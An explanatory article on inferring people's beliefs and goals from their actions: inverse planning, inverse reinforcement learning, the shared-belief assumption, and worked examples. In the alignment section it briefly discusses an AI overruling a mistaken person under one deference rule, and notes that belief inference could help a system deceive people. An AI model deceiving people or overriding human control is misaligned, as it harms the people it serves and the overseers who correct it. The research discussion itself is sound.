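# Inferring a person's beliefs and goals from their actions, and the error of assuming they share the robot's view of the world

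## Reading beliefs and goals from what a person does

Artificial intelligence, psychology and economics all study how to infer a person's beliefs and goals from behaviour. An observer watches a person act and tries to work out what the person wants and believes. People do this constantly, and psychologists call the ability theory of mind. In AI research, the observer is a robot or another AI system that needs to make these inferences to be helpful. It cannot fetch the right tool, or warn someone against using the wrong one, without some idea of what they are trying to do and what they have failed to notice.

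Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate the problem with a hospital example. Alice is a doctor and Bob is her intern. Their patient Charlie has had severe allergic reactions to penicillin, and Bob knows it. Charlie gets an ear infection, and Alice prescribes penicillin. If Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs about the case are correct, he can only conclude that she wishes to harm Charlie or that Charlie is no longer allergic. The more likely explanation is that Alice does not know about the allergy, but Bob can consider it only if he allows that her beliefs may differ from his. This explanation also suggests that he should ask her whether she has taken the allergy into account.

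Alice's action is writing the prescription. Her goal is what she is trying to achieve, and her belief is what she takes to be true, whether or not it is. Bob can see only the action, which doesn't by itself reveal her goal or her belief. A doctor who wants to cure Charlie and thinks the drug is safe writes the same prescription as a doctor who wants to harm him and knows it isn't safe. But the prescription makes it very unlikely that Alice both wants to cure Charlie and knows about his allergy. Bob therefore has to judge her goal and belief together. If he later hears that Alice read Charlie's chart that morning, he has to think worse of her intentions, even though he has heard nothing about them directly.

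### A model of someone making decisions

To turn this reasoning into a calculation, the observer needs a model of how goals and beliefs produce actions. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R that scores states or actions, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

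*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The transition function describes where the ball may end up, with more uncertainty for harder shots. Every stroke carries a one-point penalty.

The reward function is the mathematical form of a goal. It can express "reach the hole", but also a trade-off, such as a driver's preference for arriving quickly without cutting in too close. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. To compare actions, the model assigns each one a value, usually written Q:

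Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here, s is the present state, a is the action, s′ runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the best total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the average reward it makes possible later. Planning means finding the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state. The person plans using their own idea of T, so a golfer who misjudges the wind will choose a shot that looks foolish to anyone who has judged it correctly.

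An MDP also assumes that the person sees the whole state. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) points out that models of this kind therefore cannot represent a belief that differs from the true state of the world, like Alice's mistaken one.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, can model a person who doesn't know the true state of the world. The person receives only observations, which may be incomplete, and holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Alice might assign 98% to "Charlie has no allergy", and reading the chart would be an observation that sharply lowers that probability. Her policy now maps beliefs to actions, since she can act only on what she thinks is true. Baker and colleagues split the process into perceiving, updating the belief,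 and planning on the updated belief.

### Running the model backwards

A model of this kind runs forwards, from a goal and a belief to the probability of each action. The observer wants the reverse, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The left side is the posterior, the probability that the person has a particular goal and belief, given the action the observer saw. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be for a person with that goal and belief. The last term, the prior, is how probable the pair was before the observer saw the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right side for every pair, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

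The likelihood needs some allowance for human error. If the model person always chose the best action, a single slip would reduce the true explanation to a probability of zero. The common remedy is noisy rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value is the action's Q, calculated from the person's own goal and belief, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action, with zero meaning a random choice. Notation varies slightly between papers. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) has a minus sign in the exponent because it uses costs instead of rewards. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) applies the formula to whole courses of action and omits β.

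To apply the two formulas to the hospital case with invented numbers, suppose that one doctor in 10,000 wants to harm the patient, and that a doctor is unaware of an allergy like Charlie's one time in 20, whatever the goal. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the only alternative to penicillin is another antibiotic with a value of 0. For a doctor who wants a cure and does not know of the allergy, penicillin is slightly better, with a value of 1. For one who wants a cure and does know, its value is −9. For a doctor who wants to harm the patient, the corresponding values are −1 and 9.

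| Goal | Knows of the allergy? | Prior | Probability of prescribing penicillin | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | No | 5.0% | 73% | 99.4% |
| Cure | Yes | 95.0% | 0.012% | 0.32% |
| Harm | Yes | 0.0095% | 99.99% | 0.26% |
| Harm | No | 0.0005% | 27% | 0.004% |

Before the prescription, Bob would have put the probability that Alice didn't know at 5%, and afterwards he is almost sure she didn't. If he had assumed that she knew what he knows, only the two middle rows would have remained, and he would have put the probability that she meant harm at 45%.

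The table assumes that Bob is right about the allergy. Baker and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2017 model, where the observer infers the situation as well as the person's beliefs, desires and perceptions. The observer can therefore also learn about the world from the action. If Bob had good reason to think Alice was well informed, her prescription would be evidence that the allergy had gone, the third explanation in the original story.

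One action is rarely enough to identify a person's beliefs and goals. As the person keeps acting, the observer uses each posterior as the prior for the next step and multiplies it by the likelihood of the new action. The person's beliefs may also change as they see more, so the observer has to track those changes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* gives the full expression, with a probability at each step for the action, the resulting change in the world and the person's new belief.

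### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Cognitive scientists call this backward reasoning inverse planning. The observer asks which goals or beliefs would have led a planner to the actions it saw. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animated "aliens" move through mazes towards one of three marked goals, and rated the goals whenever the animation paused. When an alien walked around a wall although a gap in it offered a short cut to goal B, participants rated B lower. This effect was much weaker when the alien took the same path past a solid wall. The inverse-planning model reproduced this pattern, because a planner heading for B would have used the gap. Baker and colleagues inferred only the goal, however. They assumed that the alien saw the whole maze and therefore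 knew its true layout, and they presented this as a special case of a fuller model in which both the goal and the belief are unknown. The 2017 model is a version of that fuller model, so it treats the belief as unknown too.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a machine learning method that infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Learning the reward is harder than copying the behaviour, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a policy that is best for the expert may not be best for a robot with a different body or different capabilities. A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, solves the MDP to see how someone with that reward would act, compares the result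 with the record, adjusts the guess and repeats. The guess is often a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, so the algorithm only has to find the weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application at Google Maps that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

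Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to inverse planning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put a prior over reward functions and computed a posterior from the expert's actions. This is the formula above with "reward function" in place of "goal" and with the belief left out. They state the problem as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system", and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still treats the transition function as known and only the reward as missing. The known transition function therefore describes how the world works and also stands in for the person's belief about how it works.

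Economists, who have estimated preferences from choices in much the same way since the 1980s, call this assumption rational expectations. The assumption is easy to overlook in some newer IRL methods, which learn from recorded transitions without an explicit transition function. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still rely implicitly on the person's expectations being correct.

Robots can make the same inference while the person is still acting. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people worked with a simulated robot on travelling-salesman puzzles, visiting a set of targets by a short route. One version of the robot replanned only after the person reached a target. Another, which did better, used Bayes' rule and the assumption that the person acts rationally to predict the next target from their movements so far, and replanned before they reached it.

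In more recent work, a language model can replace the explicit planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds a structure with a person whose target design it cannot see. For each candidate design, a language model generates the moves a person would plausibly make, and the robot compares them with the moves it has observed. The robot can then approximate each design's likelihood without solving a separate decision problem for it.

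### Belief inference in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want, and a system that learns what people want by watching them faces the same problem as Bob. Critch and Krueger include "human belief inference" among the 29 research directions in their report on how technical work on AI might reduce the risk of human extinction. They argue for it largely because other directions depend on it.

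In preference learning, a system works out a person's preferences and adjusts its behaviour to them. People often fail because they have their facts wrong. Critch and Krueger argue that a system whose model of a person doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs will interpret such a failure as something the person wanted, and will help people to fail if it acts on that supposed preference.

Critch and Krueger compare two rules for when a system should defer to human judgement. Under the first, the system defers when the person is more likely to be right than it is. Under the second, it defers whenever the person will believe afterwards that it should have. The rules give different results when the person is wrong about the facts but wants the system to defer anyway, perhaps as a matter of policy, to keep humans in control. The system would then overrule the person under the first rule and defer under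 the second. Both rules require the system to estimate what the person believes, so even a designer who cares only about obedience has to build a system that can do this.

Critch and Krueger suggest extending IRL by modelling the person as someone solving a POMDP. The learner would then jointly estimate what the person believed at the start, how the person thinks actions work, and what the person wants. Critch and Krueger regard this whole research direction as "dual use", since a system that can tell what people believe is also better placed to deceive them.

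## When the robot assumes the person sees the world as it does

To judge how likely an action is given some goal, a robot has to assume something about what the person believes. Many methods make the shared-belief assumption, meaning they plan from the robot's own picture of the world, without separately modeling the person's beliefs, and take the result as what the person would do.

A robot that did without the assumption would average over everything the person might believe:

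P(action | goal) = Σ P(belief | goal) × P(action | goal, belief)

The sum runs over the possible beliefs and weights each by how probable it is that the person holds it. Under the shared-belief assumption, the robot's own belief gets a weight of one and all the others get zero, which leaves a single term:

P(action | goal) = P(action | goal, robot's belief)

The belief covers both the present state of the world, such as where the tea is, and how actions work, such as how far a boat drifts after the engine stops. The robot can be right about all of this and still be wrong in assuming that the person agrees.

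Whether a person shares the robot's beliefs is separate from how reliably they act on their own. Someone who believes the tea is in the cupboard, and goes there every time they want tea, chooses perfectly given that belief, even if the tea is somewhere else. A robot that expects the person to make many mistakes (a low β) can still judge every action by its own beliefs about the world. Sharing the robot's beliefs also doesn't mean sharing its goals, because two people can agree on every fact and want different things.

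Dragan relaxes some of these simplifications separately. In a handover task, people take an object from a robot and put it down somewhere else. Her robot assumes that the person shares its goal, which is the person's comfort, but doesn't choose perfectly. It expects them to think only of their comfort when they take the object, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it down. In a driving task, the robot car assumes that human drivers have their own goals and respond to its movements in the best way for those goals. Dragan points out that in all these models both sides still know everything.

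### The tea and the coffee

Suppose a person keeps tea in a cupboard and coffee in a drawer. Someone has swapped them, so the tea is now in the drawer, and the robot knows this. The person walks to the cupboard, and the robot has to infer which drink they want. Beforehand, it gave tea a probability of 0.8 and coffee 0.2. It assumes the person is noisily rational with β = 3, and it values the right place at 1 and the wrong place at 0.

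Since exp(3 × 1) is about 20.1 and exp(3 × 0) is 1, a person goes to the place they think is right with probability 20.1 / 21.1, or 0.953, and to the other place with probability 0.047.

Under the shared-belief assumption, someone who wants tea knows that it is in the drawer, so they would go to the cupboard only by a slip. Someone who wants coffee would go there on purpose. The robot multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood:

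Tea: 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.038

Coffee: 0.2 × 0.953 = 0.191

Probability of tea: 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.191) = 0.17

The robot now thinks that the person probably wants coffee.

Now suppose the robot allows a 0.7 chance that the person missed the swap. Each likelihood becomes an average over someone who missed it and someone who didn't:

Cupboard, if they want tea: 0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.681

Cupboard, if they want coffee: 0.7 × 0.047 + 0.3 × 0.953 = 0.319

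Probability of tea: (0.8 × 0.681) / (0.8 × 0.681 + 0.2 × 0.319) = 0.90

The same walk to the cupboard is now moderate evidence that the person wants tea, when before it was strong evidence that they didn't. The robot's probability that the person missed the swap also rises from 0.7 to 0.89, which is useful for the robot to know if it can tell them where the tea is.

### Testing the argument

The example follows a general argument:

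1. The robot scores each action with its own model of the world.
2. The person chooses with theirs.
3. Where the two models differ, an action that makes sense to the person can look like a poor way to reach the goal they really have.
4. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards goals that make the action look good.

If all this holds, the robot ends up believing in a goal that the person doesn't have.

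By default, robots score a person's actions with their own model of the world, because most IRL methods use the known transition function to represent the person's beliefs as well. This applies to all three models of behaviour that Skalse and Abate (2022) list as the most common in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: optimality, noisy rationality and maximal causal entropy. The last describes someone who seeks reward while keeping their choices as random as possible.

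There is good evidence that people act on their own models of the world. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite psychological studies in which people underestimated inertia or overestimated their control over chance events. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to compensate properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The flight paths alone can't show how much of this came from a false belief about gravity and how much from trouble with the controls. But a robot that assumed the players fully understood the game would tend to infer that they were aiming for the place where they crashed.

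A robot needn't treat everyone as misinformed, because people and robots mostly agree in familiar settings. On most mornings nobody has swapped the tea and the coffee, so assuming that the person shares the robot's view does no harm and saves the robot a difficult inference. Even after a swap, the robot may have good reason to think the person knows. If the chance that they missed it were only 5%, the probability that they wanted tea would be 0.29, and coffee would be the right guess.

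The robot still shouldn't set the chance that the person is mistaken to zero without checking. Tea becomes the better guess again once that chance exceeds about 17%, and whether the person was in the room during the swap could easily move the estimate across that threshold. The person might also make the mistake out of habit, going straight to the cupboard because the tea has always been there.

A difference in belief misleads the robot only if it changes how the actions compare. If the person is wrong about where the sugar is, the robot can interpret their walk to the cupboard just as it would have otherwise. Even when the difference matters, sometimes the robot merely fails to learn from the action. Suppose the tea had moved to a high shelf, leaving the cupboard empty and the coffee in the drawer. According to the robot's map, the cupboard would then be equally useless for either drink,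 so the probability of tea would stay at 0.8. A robot that allowed the same 0.7 chance that the person had missed the move would raise it to 0.98.

The robot is misled only if a wrong goal also fits the action better than the true one. With only two drinks to consider, that goal is coffee. IRL often considers every possible reward function, and then one always fits. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, some reward function would produce exactly that policy under noisy rationality. The robot can find a goal that explains any behaviour, however odd, so it gets no warning that its assumption is false. If the person's mistake makes them fail every time, the best-fitting goal may be to fail, as Critch and Krueger warn.

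A robot that infers the wrong goal may still predict the person well. If it thinks the person wants coffee, it will expect them to go to the cupboard again tomorrow, and it will be right until they discover the swap. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that someone who uses IRL only to imitate behaviour doesn't need to know the person's true intentions. But a robot does need to know them if it has to hand the person a drink or act after the kitchen has changed.

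The robot's confidence in the wrong goal also depends on β. In the first calculation, the probability of tea would be 1% at β = 6 and 60% at β = 1. A lower β reduces the error, but the robot also learns less from every well-informed choice. That loss is smaller if the robot lowers β only where it suspects a mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to training language models on human preferences, lowering β for judgements that look biased.

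### When the person knows more than the robot

The robot can also be the one who is mistaken. Suppose it believes the tea is still in the cupboard, but last night the person moved the tea to the drawer and put the coffee in the cupboard. The person now goes to the drawer. If the robot assumes the person shares its beliefs, its calculation is the same as before with the two places swapped, and it again puts the probability that the person wants tea at 0.17.

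Allowing only the person's beliefs to be false would fix only half of this problem. If the robot treats its own map as fact but gives the person a 0.7 chance of being wrong, it will correctly infer, with a probability of 0.90, that they want tea. But it will then send them to the cupboard, where the coffee is, because its own map is wrong.

To do better, the robot has to allow for its map being wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to someone having made the swap without its noticing, and assumes that the person would know. Once it sees them go to the drawer, the probability that they want tea is 0.65, and the probability that the tea has moved rises from 0.3 to 0.59.

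A single trip to an unexpected place could mean that either the person's information or the robot's is out of date. The robot needs other evidence, such as who was in the kitchen last, to tell which. Its best guess about the person's goal may be the same in both cases, even though the person needs different help.

### Options the person never considered

People can also pass over an option because they never noticed it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

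The options that the person really chooses from make up the choice set. In noisy rationality, the choice set determines what goes into the denominator:

P(choice) = exp(β × value of the choice) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

If the shopper noticed only one pack, the sum has a single term and the probability of buying that pack is 1, whatever they like. The purchase is then no evidence of their taste. The robot assumes the shopper also saw a second pack, so it includes that pack in the sum and treats the purchase as evidence of a preference.

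This error overlaps with the shared-belief assumption. The shopper doesn't know about the dull pack, and the robot reasons as if they did. But the robot's list of options can also be wrong because the person can't do something, such as reach the top shelf, even if they know what is up there.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in four simulated grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, while the robot interpreted the choice using another. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot performed than it would have done with the correct list. The median regret was zero, since the robot's plan often came out the same. The averages varied much more:

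| How the robot's list differs from the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Both contain the best route, but each also has routes the other lacks | 0.00 |
| The robot's list has everything on the person's, plus the best route | 0.23 |
| The robot's list has the best route but lacks some of the person's | 2.06 |

In the last arrangement, the regret reached 24.7 in one case, and the robot could infer the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues describe a person who has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. Every alternative on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava, so the robot concludes that the person prefers long routes with as much lava as possible.

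Some mismatches do no harm on average. If the person would pick the same route from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss for the robot into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. But real oversights follow patterns. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67.

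Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because this makes the worst arrangement less likely. A long list wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the problem is that the robot's list is already longer than the shopper's. The researchers also suggest that the robot could check its list with the person.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a similar oversight in teaching. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. If the robot assumes that the demonstration covers everything that matters, it may learn the wrong preference about the distance to people. In the paper's method, the robot works out which aspects the teacher neglected, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks the teacher to choose between movements that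 differ in those aspects. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

### How large the damage can be

No robot will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues prove that it can, and they also prove a second result that limits this error. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They measure the error in the goal by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the reward function.

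For any task with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, and any finite record of behaviour, even a small error in the robot's model of a person can make it badly wrong about that person's goal. However small the error allowed, there is some possible person who never departs from the model by more than that in any situation, but the robot's estimate of their goal has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

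To construct such a person, Hong and colleagues start from the robot's model and raise the probability of only the actions the robot recorded, within extremely narrow intervals. This hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but the recorded actions are the robot's only evidence. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist. By contrast, an ordinary false belief, such as a mistaken idea of gravity, changes how a person steers throughout the flight, whether or not a robot is recording.

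The good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. If the condition holds, and the data would point to a single reward function under the correct model, then the expected squared error in the goal is at most a constant times the average divergence. For a person with a false idea of how actions work, the divergence has its own limit:

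divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and Δ is the largest difference between the person's transition probabilities and the ones in the robot's model. As Δ shrinks to zero, so does the error in the inferred goal. This is encouraging for anyone building better models of people, but the limit on that error can be very loose. In one set of grid worlds that Hong and colleagues use, there are 5 actions, the goal is worth 3 and γ is 0.98, so the formula allows a divergence of 75,000 times Δ, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for a mistake of ordinary size.

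Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring than the formula. In the grid worlds, a simulated person could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or take a dangerous path past lava to a larger one. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, which the person underestimated. If the person took the dangerous path, a robot that assumed they knew the risk would overestimate the value of the larger reward. This error grew gradually as the gap widened between the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it. In Lunar Lander, the researchers moved the robot's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the behaviour of the ten human players, and the robot inferred the landing pad's position more accurately.

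In each of these tests the robot had to infer only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so there was little room for strange interpretations. Log-concavity can also fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on their limit where the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong goal without knowing it.

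Skalse and Abate allow the person to have any reward function and reach much harsher conclusions. In their 2022 paper, they work out which errors an algorithm based on noisy rationality can tolerate and still find a reward function with the right optimal policies. The algorithm succeeds if the person's most probable action in every state is the one that is actually best, so a wrong β does no harm once there is enough data. A false belief can break this condition by making a bad action the most probable one. Skalse and Abate prove that the algorithm can guarantee the right optimal policies only if it has exactly the transition function the person plans with. They presumed at the time that a nearly correct transition function would give a nearly correct result.

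Even a small error in the robot's model of the person can cause a large error in the goal it infers. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the person's transition function differs even slightly from the robot's, the robot can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, so in the worst case its inferred goal may be no closer to the truth than one picked at random. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about the discount factor.

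They illustrate the result with a grid on which the robot knows that every move goes where the person intends. The person thinks the floor is slippery and that a move to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person gets 2 for either diagonal move to the right and −1 for a straight move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. They expect trying to go right to give them (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1 on average, so they go right. The robot sees this and concludes that they like going straight right. On the real floor, going right gives them −1, and going left would give them 1.

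For the worst case to occur, a person with a smaller false belief has to care more about an outcome they think is rare. If the person in the example thought there was only a 1% chance of slipping, a diagonal move to the right would have to be worth 199 to have the same effect. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by limiting the size of rewards and requiring log-concavity, which is largely why their result is so much milder. Their limits seem reasonable for choosing a drink. But people who drive or perform surgery care far more about a rare accident than about the usual outcome, so a small mistake about risk can badly distort what a robot infers.

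Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions whose values are all close to zero can be nearly identical and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own result covers only the worst case over all reward functions. They accept that a robot might avoid that case by considering only some reward functions, provided that the person's true one is among them.

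Neither set of theorems shows how often large errors happen. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various systematic irrationalities and compared a robot that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the robot's inferences far more than the differences between the types did. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead, and took a small nearby reward because a larger one was beyond that range. The robot that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better. This person was short-sighted rather than misinformed, but a robot that doesn't know what someone has failed to see will make the same inference.

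### The 2016 bus collision

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a public bus in Mountain View, California. Google described the accident that month in *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a report now on the website of its successor, Waymo. The car had pulled towards the kerb to prepare for a right turn, in a lane wide enough for other traffic to pass on its left. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped and waited for some traffic to pass. It then began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was passing at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

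Before Google's self-driving car collided with a bus in California, it predicted what the bus driver would do from what it supposed about the driver, rather than inferring the driver's goal from an action. Assuming that a person shares the robot's beliefs can spoil this kind of prediction too. The car had the information that it was about to pull out, but the driver may have had no reason to expect it. The accident report quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California* (2016) describes traffic continuing past the stopped car while the bus approached from behind. Google said it could "imagine the bus driver assumed we were going to stay put". If so, the car predicted the driver's behaviour as though the driver knew the car's plan.

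But Google was guessing about the bus driver, who may instead have seen the car start to move and expected it to give way to a bus. In that case the driver knew about the conflict, and the software wrongly predicted how the driver would resolve it. The report gives no basis for the software's prediction except that the car was ahead, so the collision is only a possible example of the shared-belief assumption. According to DW, the car's test driver also thought the bus would yield and did not take control before the collision. People, too, tend to assume that others know what they know.

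After reviewing the accident and thousands of variations on it in a simulator, Google's engineers changed the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This makes a car more cautious around buses, whatever their reason for not stopping. But it wouldn't help the car recognise that the driver of a small car hadn't realised the self-driving car was about to move.

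## Inferring what a person believes about how the world works

A driver sees ice on the road before a junction, brakes almost where she would on a dry road, and slides over the stop line. She knew the state of the road, but she was wrong about what braking would do on it. Researchers use the term "internal dynamics" for a person's beliefs about what each action will cause. Mathematically, these are the transition function T that the person plans with, which may differ from the real one.

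Suppose a robot in the car knows that she wants to stop at the line. With invented numbers, stopping in time is worth 4 to her, and braking late saves a little time, worth 1. On this ice, early braking works 90% of the time and late braking 10%. A driver who underestimates the ice thinks that early braking always works and that late braking works 95% of the time. With β = 1, the two beliefs lead to very different behaviour:

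| What the driver believes about braking | Value of braking early | Value of braking late | Probability of braking late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3.6 | 1.4 | 10% |
| The ice makes little difference | 4.0 | 4.8 | 69% |

If one driver in five underestimates how slippery the ice is, seeing the driver brake late raises the probability that she is one of them from 20% to 63%. The robot can work this out because it knows her goal. If it had to infer her goal and assumed she knew how slippery the ice was, it would conclude that she didn't care much about stopping.

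### Fitting the dynamics to the actions

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built an algorithm on this idea. IRL normally takes the dynamics as given and infers the reward. Their algorithm first uses tasks with known rewards to infer the dynamics the person believes in, then uses those dynamics to infer what the person wants on new tasks.

Their model of the person is noisy rationality with β left out, since making all the rewards larger has the same effect as raising it:

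P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. The values come from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The upper line has the same form as the planning equation for an ordinary MDP, with a reward that can also depend on the next state. The lower line makes the equation soft by giving a somewhat higher value to a state with several good actions, whereas an ordinary planner values a state by its best action alone. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same choice probabilities from models in which the person always picks the best action, and the choices look random only because the person responds to things the observer can't see.

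The T in the soft Bellman equation is the one the person believes in, and it never appears directly in the data. A robot that wants to learn how the world really works can record a state, an action and the state that followed. To learn what the person believes, it would need the state they expected to follow, and it can't observe that. But T determines Q, and Q determines how probable each action is, so the robot can search for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable. Formally, it minimises

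Σ −log P(a | s)

over all the recorded actions, on condition that Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for every state and action. Each task has its own Q because its rewards differ, but all tasks share one T. In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty: they square the difference between the two sides of the equation, multiply it by a constant, and add it to the quantity they minimise. When the states are continuous, they check the equation only at a sample of states and actions, and usually assume that the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

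Once the robot has T, it can run ordinary IRL on a new task with the person's dynamics in place of the real ones. It can also help with a task whose reward it doesn't know. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The robot works out where the person expected their action to lead, then carries out whichever action really leads closest to there:

a = argmin KL( T_person(s′ | s, a_person) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

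The robot picks the action with the smallest KL divergence between what the person expected and what would really happen. It then does something other than what the person pressed, which people may not always accept.

### Why one task is not enough

With only one task, the algorithm can find a T that fits the record but has nothing to do with what the person believes. Suppose the task is to reach a target in a grid. A T in which only the buttons the person pressed take them straight to the target would fit their behaviour almost perfectly, however badly they did, because under that T none of their presses would be mistakes.

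Reddy and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to watch the person on several tasks. T has to be the same in each task, so if the person presses "left" in the middle of the grid both when the target is at the top and when it is at the bottom, that press can't lead straight to the target both times.

The other remedy is a prior that keeps the believed dynamics near the real ones. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person expects each action to do what some action really does:

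T_person(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_intended) × f(a_intended | s, a)

The function f gives the probability that a person who presses button a intends the action a_intended. It can describe someone who has mixed up the buttons, but it rules out the belief that one press can carry them across the grid, because the formula allows only outcomes that some real action could produce. It would describe the driver on the ice less well, since she expects the car to stop in a shorter distance than any braking could achieve.

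### Simulated people with false beliefs

The appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes tests on a seven-by-seven grid, with each square serving as the target in one task. The simulated people mixed up the four direction buttons. Some had the same confusion everywhere, so that "left" might always take them down. For others, the confusion varied across the grid. The algorithm recovered their beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks rose, and did much better when the confusion was the same everywhere. The prior helped in some of those cases, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

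Another simulated person used arrow keys to move a point to a target. The keys controlled the point's acceleration, so it kept drifting after a press. The person believed that it moved only while they pressed a key, so the point swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred that this person believed the point had no inertia. When the computer used this inference to correct the key presses, the point tended to go straight to the target.

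Reddy and colleagues then returned to the grid to test whether knowing people's false beliefs would help a robot infer their goals. A robot learned a reward function from people who had the buttons mixed up, then acted on it, and its actions were scored by the true reward function. The robot learned the right rewards when it used IRL with the inferred dynamics, but not when it used standard IRL, which assumed that the people knew what the buttons did.

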